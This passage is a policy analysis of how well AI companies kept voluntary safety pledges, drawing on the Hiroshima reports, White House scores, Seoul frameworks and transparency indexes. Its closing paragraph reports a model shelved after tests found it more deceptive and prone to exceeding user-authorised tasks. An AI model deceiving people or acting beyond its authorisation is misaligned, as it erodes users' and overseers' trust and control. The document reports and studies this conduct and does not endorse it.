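In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process. Its 11 actions include assessing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code isn't tied to a particular upcoming law, so it is only loosely an early compliance pledge. It is useful here because companies' reports on it are public and dated.

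The OECD opened the reporting scheme in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that promised to take part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The deadline was 15 April, and by 23 April the OECD had published reports from twelve of the thirteen. It published Amazon's on 31 October, about six months after the others.

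The second round has gone less well. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler questionnaire, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, about 20 of some 55 named organisations had a new report on the OECD's list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. More may follow, because the OECD accepts reports all year and published most of the new ones in a single batch in October. Many of the missing organisations are also small French companies with few staff to spare. Ten of the thirteen companies from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, which wasn't among the named organisations, so companies could report without having pledged to.

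Anyone can make this comparison, because the OECD publishes both the names of those who promised and the reports they submitted. The Commission could allow the same check on the AI Pact by publishing the date each signatory joined and the date of its report.

Companies' claims about their practices in the Hiroshima reports are much harder to check. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication. It does analyse them, and its *How are AI developers managing risks?* drew on 20 submissions. In announcing that paper, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, a conclusion based on the companies' own descriptions.

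In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and other researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology took a more sceptical view of the first 24 reports. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. Many described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test results. This is a particular weakness because the code encourages developers to share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities (*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, 2024).

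The questionnaire was partly responsible, because many of its 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered the whole company. About a third relied heavily on links, often to pages that the company could later change. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, even though they had the resources to give more, and pointed to documents they had already published.

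This makes it hard for readers to tell a strong report from a weak one, and companies may not want that to change. Bogen and colleagues summarise interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

The reports may still have had effects inside companies. Bogen and colleagues gathered 110 survey responses and interviewed people involved in the scheme, and concluded that writing a report could help an organisation find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what. Companies could benefit in this way even if no outsider read the report. However, the companies themselves described this benefit, and nobody has measured how often it led to a change in a product.

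Open questions let companies choose which risks to discuss. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the Hiroshima scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, which excluded several leading AI developers that weren't listed. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals or values. These figures don't measure safety work, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. But they do suggest that in voluntary reports, companies will say most about the risks they are used to discussing.

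Disclosure can change behaviour under stricter conditions. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. But the reports were mandatory, and readers can compare emissions figures from year to year. Neither the AI Pact nor the Hiroshima scheme has produced anything like that for AI.

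### What surveys say about readiness

Surveys could fill some of the gap because they also reach companies that never signed a pledge. But most existing surveys come from organisations with something to sell or a position to defend, and they measure how prepared companies feel, which is weak evidence of what those companies have done.

Littler, a law firm that advises employers, asks European businesses about the AI Act every year. Its *European Employer Survey Report* (2025) draws on responses from more than 400 business leaders, in-house lawyers and human resources executives. Of these, 18 percent said their organisations were very prepared to comply, and 20 percent said they were not prepared at all. Littler described these levels as "relatively static" compared with the 2024 edition, which had nearly 630 respondents.

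Self-reported readiness had barely moved even though the main deadline was a year closer, which is some evidence against the idea that companies prepare steadily as a law approaches. Even so, companies may have done more work while also discovering how much remained, and late standards made it hard to finish. The respondents were also mostly employers that use AI rather than companies that develop it, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

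In September 2024, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported that only 24 percent of companies had engaged with the AI Act, including just 3 percent that had done so intensively (*Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act*, 2024). Bitkom (2026) later reported that 93 percent of companies affected by the Act expected rather high or very high effort in implementing it. Bitkom has an interest in that finding because its members must comply, and a company can expect great effort without having begun. The same study found that 43 percent of companies offered no AI training. Some of them may not have been covered by the Act's literacy duty, which applies only to companies that provide or use AI, and many German companies don't use it. But the figure does suggest that the duty hadn't made training universal.

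Vision Compliance (2026), a firm that sells advice on regulation, reported a more alarming figure of 78 percent of enterprises being unprepared. It based this on assessments of its own clients in eight industries. Companies that hire a compliance adviser may be less ready than others, more worried, or richer, so the figure can't be used to estimate how ready European companies are in general.

These figures all come from before July 2026, when the delay became law, so they can't show whether companies slowed down in response. Littler repeated its survey with nearly 500 respondents in August and September 2026, and those answers are the first in its series that could reflect the final timetable (Littler, 2026). But readiness would still be a misleading measure, because a company that has done nothing new may feel better prepared now that it has sixteen more months. It would be more informative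 to ask whether the company had cancelled or postponed a particular piece of work, such as mapping its systems. Researchers would also have to ask whether it had signed the AI Pact, so that they could compare signatories with other companies.

### Who monitors each scheme

Among the main schemes, only the Code of Practice has a regulator that can examine a signatory's work and punish a breach of the law behind it. The amended AI Act also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The other schemes depend on companies' willingness to report and on outsiders noticing when they don't.

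| Scheme | Who receives reports | Are they public? | Who checks them | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No designated recipient | Companies promised public reports on major new models | No official checker; outside researchers can assess what is public | No formal penalty |
| Seoul commitments | No central recipient | Companies promised to publish their safety frameworks | No official checker; outside researchers can read the frameworks | No formal penalty |
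| AI Pact | AI Office, once, after twelve months | Only if the company publishes its report; the Commission has released a summary | The Commission describes no verification | No formal penalty, since the pledges aren't legally binding |
| Hiroshima code | OECD, with annual updates encouraged | Yes, in full | The OECD analyses the reports but doesn't verify them | No formal penalty, though a missing report is visible |
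| Code of Practice for GPAI models | AI Office | Mostly not | AI Office, with powers since August 2026 to demand documents and evaluate models | Fines for breaching the Act; for models on the market before August 2025, only from August 2027 |

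## Outside scoring of the White House commitments

No official body checks whether companies keep the White House commitments, so the best evidence comes from outsiders who read what the companies publish. The most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in July 2024. On average, the 16 companies earned 53.3 percent of the available points, though the paper's abstract and other versions give figures between 52 and 54 percent.

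### How a company earns a point

The White House document is three pages long and doesn't specify what a company must do to keep each promise. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

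With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then discussed the other 117. When about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the 75.6 percent overstates how consistent the scoring was. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

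For external red-teaming, for example, the companies had promised a detailed testing regime that drew on independent experts. To earn the point, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to outside testing, explain what the outsiders did, and distinguish it from internal testing. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, didn't count. Eight companies earned the point, including OpenAI for its network of outside testers and Cohere for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM didn't earn it because, although it had brought in another company to test its Granite models, it hadn't described how the testing worked.

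Amazon didn't get the point either. In their full list of justifications, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had found no relevant evidence, but under another indicator they noted that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming without giving the results. Four weeks after the cut-off, Schrantz (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, that the company had worked with other companies on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th*). Amazon might have earned the point with a fuller document or a later cut-off, without changing how it tests its models.

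### Where companies scored well and badly

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, or four points out of 30, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
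| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Internal and external red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Companies did best on some things they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.

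Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. The published paper gives both averages in the table. The higher one includes three points that the researchers gave Palantir by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models.

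### What the scores can't measure

Only one of the eight commitments, covering seven of the 30 indicators, was a promise to publish anything. On the other 23 indicators, a company could privately do everything it had promised and still score zero. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it didn't say whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

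Withholding some details about how model weights are protected may be good security, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But they point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but the 17 percent figure is only weak evidence that their security is poor.

Points awarded by default make the scores too high. Eight companies whose flagship models didn't generate images or sound got all four points for marking such content. Palantir also got three points by default for model weights, and Amazon got one because its flagship models didn't generate audio. In total, companies earned 36 of their 256 points for promises that didn't apply to them, including half of Palantir's 14 points. Leaving out the inapplicable indicators would lower the average to about 49 percent. The eight companies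 that made image or audio models still averaged about 84 percent on marking content. However, a company can document a watermark that fails in practice, and only product tests can reveal that failure.

Published documents are also poor evidence of how well a company carries out a practice. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, partly because they believed its bug bounty covered problems with its models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, reported that the bounty excluded such problems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. He argued that the promise on bug bounties was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models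 arguably kept it.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o, an earlier flagship model, in one week. Wang and colleagues couldn't account for such a report under their method. They also gave a company credit for a constructive step even if its other conduct worked against that step. For example, Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

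The study's most important gap for measuring any effect of the pledge is that it has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. Companies also earned some points for work they did before the pledge. Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a 2019 document, and two of Meta's points cite pages from 2022.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report soon after making commitments, for example within six months, partly to clarify what they did differently because of the commitments. This would help, though each company would have to estimate what it would have done otherwise.

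### Early and late signatories

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent (42.5 in the paper's first version). Excluding the inapplicable indicators would widen the gap from 24 points to about 30.

A gap like this would be expected even if the pledge changed nothing, because firms already doing most of what it covered would probably sign first. Extra time to comply is a poor explanation, because the groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

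The commitments suit some companies much more than others. The July text was written for developers of the most powerful models. In September, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, but it kept essentially the same promises for companies such as Palantir, which mostly sells software that uses AI.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, separates high and low scorers even more clearly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten. They earned some points for membership itself, because the Forum lets companies share information about risks. Without the two indicators this affected, the gap is still about 30 percentage points, down from 34.

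The July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. If signing early made companies more careful, Inflection should have scored well too. It scored 36.7 percent, below the September average. One company is not enough to be sure, but this suggests that being a large developer of leading models matters more than signing early.

Scoring both groups as they stood in June 2023 would be a much better test. If the gap was already about 24 points, selection or a better fit would explain it. If each group improved after its own signing date while similar non-signatories didn't, the pledge would be a more plausible cause.

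### Asking the companies directly

In July 2024, a year after the commitments were made, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, all except Inflection replied. The magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report flaws. These findings broadly agree with the later scores, but both assessments relied on the companies' own accounts, so they could share the same errors.

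The Brennan Center asked companies about both the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, but rated only the accord. In the accord, 27 technology companies promised at a security conference in Munich in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content about elections. They had three main chances to report on their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December.

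The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85 percent of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half responded to each of the other two requests. Across all three requests, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the accord's eight commitments, even though one of the eight was public transparency. The senator's letter seems to have drawn more answers than the companies' own promise to report, though the companies may have tired of answering similar questions.

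These ratings measure reporting even more than Wang and colleagues' scores do. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its appendix that the researchers assumed good faith and didn't verify companies' claims. Companies that hadn't filed a report received 65.5 percent of the "not met or no information provided" ratings.

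The Brennan Center gave Google two different ratings for its work on public education because Google described that work differently in two documents. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned supporting media literacy without giving specifics, and the commitment was rated as partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, and the commitment was rated as met. The Brennan Center handled inapplicable promises better than Wang and colleagues, who gave companies credit for them, because it left them unrated.

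During Donald Trump's transition in late 2024, FedScoop found only a handful of companies that would say publicly whether they were keeping the commitments they had made to the Biden White House. The others may have kept them quietly. If companies had signed to avoid a law, their effort should have weakened around this time, but Wang and colleagues' cut-off came three weeks before Trump took office, so their scores don't cover his presidency.

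Canada could offer a similar test. Its 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI covers accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. The law expected to follow the code lapsed, so scoring the signatories before and after the lapse would help show whether they had been preparing for the law or would have followed the code anyway.

### Did the same companies become more open?

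The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies annually out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The index and the White House study share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, but the index has the advantage of covering several years and including companies that never signed the commitments.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Of the six White House signatories scored in both 2024 and 2025, only IBM improved, by 31 points. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29.

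Part of this fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of its indicators for 2025, adding more on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also changed which companies they scored. Anthropic didn't submit a report that year, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

Changes in rank are harder to attribute to the new indicators, because every company was scored on the same ones. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-last in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs gave figures for the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

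Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to report on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. The index also covers matters they hadn't promised to disclose, such as training data and computing power, so a lower index score doesn't mean that a signatory broke its promise. This difference in coverage helps to explain why the two rankings differ so much. IBM scored 53.3 percent on the White House commitments but 95 in the 2025 index, the index's highest score to date. OpenAI came first on the commitments but was in the index's middle group, which averaged 36.

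Some companies that never signed the White House commitments also became more open, and others became less open. AI21 Labs's score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 despite its lapses, while Mistral's fell by 37 points in the last year. Signing therefore doesn't seem related to whether a company became more or less open, though there are too few companies to rule out a modest effect.

The rise in 2024 is easier to explain, because the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. Asking companies directly and publishing their scores seems to have increased openness more than a general promise did, though much of the gain didn't last.

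Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The researchers finalised their scores before October 2025, less than three months after the Commission published the Code. The Code had little time to change what companies disclosed, so it is more likely that companies which already disclosed more chose to sign.

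### The case for the commitments

Defenders of the commitments value them more for what they led to than for how well each company complied. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and showed policymakers prototypes of possible policies. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, called them a foundation for work with policymakers and governments around the world.

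Google made a similar case in its reply to the Brennan Center, which published the reply alongside Schrantz's email. Under the red-teaming promise, Google listed a fund for independent safety research, initially worth $10 million, that it had created with the Frontier Model Forum's other founders and philanthropic partners. Under the security promise, it cited the Coalition for Secure AI, which it launched with other companies in July 2024 to share security tools and practices.

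The Forum is the strongest example. Signatories had promised to establish or join a body for developing shared safety standards, and four of the original seven founded the Forum that same month. It has since published technical reports partly intended to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. But the speed suggests that the four companies were already planning the Forum when they signed, so the promise may have described their plan more than caused it.

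If the defenders are right, comparing signatories with other companies could understate the effect of the commitments. Any company can copy a testing method or adopt a shared standard for marking images, so non-signatories would improve too and the gap would shrink. Researchers would have to trace how particular practices spread, which is much harder than scoring documents.

Google also listed new pledges as evidence that it was keeping the old ones. It cited the elections accord under its promise to mark AI-generated content, and the Seoul commitments under its promise to share information. Outsiders can at least check a fund's money or a research coalition's members, but the Seoul commitments help the defenders' case only if companies kept them.

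## Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to test than the White House ones because anyone can check whether a company published its safety framework by the deadline. The 16 companies that signed in May 2024 promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The companies also promise to explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds and, if they can't, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

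The text allows the companies to change their approach as the science develops, but they have to publicly explain what they changed and why. The promises about models cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A signatory with weaker models could therefore argue that it had no model to hold back, though it had still promised to publish a framework.

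### Who met the deadline

Three of the 16 had frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and keeps a public list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines that list with dates from an archived copy in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

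| First framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Shortly before or at the February 2025 deadline | Meta (3 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon, G42, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 at the latest | Cohere, Naver |
| None for severe risks, but a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

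Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Thirteen companies signed in Seoul without a framework, and seven of them had published one by March 2025. Most of the seven seem to have done so late in that period. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which appeared four months after the summit, counted only four companies worldwide with a framework. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week before the deadline.

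The timing is good evidence that the pledge affected what companies did. Neither US nor EU law required them to publish a safety framework in February 2025, and nothing else that week explains why several would publish at once. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August, so some companies may already have been drafting similar documents. In that case, the pledge led them to publish a few months earlier.

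Signing made no visible difference to some companies. Zhipu signed but hasn't published a safety framework, and neither have Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that didn't sign.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. Six had met every part of the commitment, and the other ten had failed to meet at least one. Six companies got an F, probably the same six that had no framework for severe risks. The remaining four presumably got grades in between.

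The Midas Project graded the quality of each policy as written and, where it had evidence, how the company had carried it out. The grades were one organisation's opinions, and it graded strictly. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and the project considered the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta and xAI were among the ten that fell short, even though both had published something. Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which let it decide how much protection was commercially practical.

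### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfilled only part of the Seoul promise, which also required the framework to include thresholds and a commitment to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three elements: those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta and Microsoft.

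Cohere's framework has none of the three. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and Cohere argues that the research on AI systems acting autonomously is too immature to plan around. The company had promised thresholds for severe risks, though its view of the risks may be defensible.

METR recorded whether each element was present, which is weak evidence of how strong it was. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, examined the same twelve companies much more closely. They scored each company on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how it identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is in charge.

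A company gets 0 percent on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25 percent for addressing it partially, 50 percent for a moderately detailed approach, and so on up to 100. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

The table also gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

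| Company | First framework | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | After | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | After | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 20% | C |
| Amazon | After | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | After | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | After | 16% | Not graded |
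| xAI | After | 16% | D |
| Magic | After | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | After | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | After | 8% | Not graded |

The three companies with frameworks before Seoul averaged 29 percent, and the nine that published later averaged 16. Selection could explain this gap, and the early companies had also had longer to revise their frameworks. But Google DeepMind scored below both G42 and Meta, so an early start didn't guarantee a more detailed document. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which the researchers disclose.)

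None of these scores shows that a company broke its promise, because the criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues took them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

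Every company scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Companies mostly used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. In the Seoul pledge, they had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but this wording often makes that impossible.

The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. But executives usually had final authority, and most companies had no independent body to challenge them. Seven scored zero on internal audit of their risk management.

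The Future of Life Institute instead had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts read evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. They criticized weak independent oversight, thresholds that weren't quantitative, and promises that depended on what competitors did.

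xAI's grade for frameworks, a D, was only slightly better than the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba received without having published one. The reviewers gave those two some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Mistral, which had signed in Seoul and published nothing, got an F.

These grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish a framework, since Meta and Nvidia also release model weights and both published one.

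The institute also reported that Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, while implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI was still in progress. These findings bear closely on whether companies followed through, but the information came largely from the companies, and the institute says it can't verify their claims.

### Missing and late safety work

xAI provides the clearest example of a company breaking a promise in its own framework. It had committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework from that February had also included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the draft's threshold, and that the final version, published in August, no longer contained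 it.

The pledge probably explains why xAI had a draft by the deadline, since the company had shown little interest in such documents before. But the pledge evidently wasn't enough to make xAI follow the draft when Grok 4 was ready. Commercial pressure to release the model is a plausible reason, though xAI may also have regarded the draft as provisional. No law then required the company to publish a report.

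OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". In Seoul the companies had promised to assess risks before deployment, but it is unclear from the text whether giving a model to one's own staff counts as deployment. Staff can misuse a model too, and a model with access to a company's systems could do damage there. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse without disclosing it. The most likely reason for the early internal use is convenience, as engineers want to use a new model as soon as it works.

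Meta promised in April 2026 to publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave. By early June the institute had found none for Muse Spark, Meta's flagship model. Two months is too short a time to call the promise broken, but the comparison could be repeated in the next edition.

### Loosened and rewritten frameworks

Companies have often revised their frameworks, and the revisions are a useful record because outsiders can compare versions line by line. Stelling and colleagues did this for two companies that published new versions during their study.

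In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, saying only that it might do so.

Google DeepMind loosened parts of its framework in September 2025. It replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the policy with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also replaced its example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, a doubling of the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a comparison to "historical rates". The new version allows the company to release a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. But the company also tightened the framework by adding coverage of harmful manipulation and of models that resist human control.

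Without an explanation, it's hard to tell whether changes like these reflect better understanding or weaker commitment. Replacing a number with a vaguer threshold may be more honest if the number had no basis. Both companies agreed in Seoul to explain such changes, but neither clearly justified the weaker wording.

Anthropic made the most important change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, whether it would consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors are doing. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation. METR's *Published company policies* shows four further versions of the policy by November 2026.

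The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A serious argument for these clauses is that if one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the most careful company will have lost its influence over the technology. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has argued more mildly that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The counterargument is that if every company measures itself against the others, any one of them can lower the standard for all.

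The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a company that went ahead with a model above its threshold because a rival had done so would break its promise not to develop or deploy it. Anthropic could reply that the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and that it did explain. But on that reading, a signatory can withdraw any promise by publishing its reasons, so even the promise not to develop or deploy such models, the strongest made in Seoul, never constrained the signatories much.

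Commercial interest explains the competitor clauses better than the law does, since no law required the companies to weaken anything. But the law may have affected the timing. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in the two months before California made it a legal duty to follow them, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after that duty took effect. A company has more reason to remove a promise when breaking it could lead to a fine. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, and competition between the companies was also intensifying.

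By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. A pause would take effect only if leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company committed to pausing first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause.

### Releases that companies held back

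Withholding a finished model is the most expensive form of substantive adoption, because the company gives up revenue. Outsiders can also see that the model isn't on sale. Two cases from 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes withhold a model.

In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model can find and exploit software flaws. The Future of Life Institute describes thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model is in practice at finding them.

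Anthropic's decision to supply its model only to selected organisations looks like what companies promised in Seoul, which was to deploy a dangerous model only with measures that keep the risk down. However, Anthropic had a policy of this kind before Seoul, and a public disaster caused by its model would have been ruinous for the company. It also gave up less by restricting the model than it would have by withholding it completely. The pledge is therefore less necessary than these other reasons to explain the decision.

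In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a successor with safeguards the company judged good enough. The US government disagreed, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension. The order was issued under export-control rules and had nothing to do with voluntary promises.

OpenAI came closer to simply withholding a model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to alignment tests in which the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

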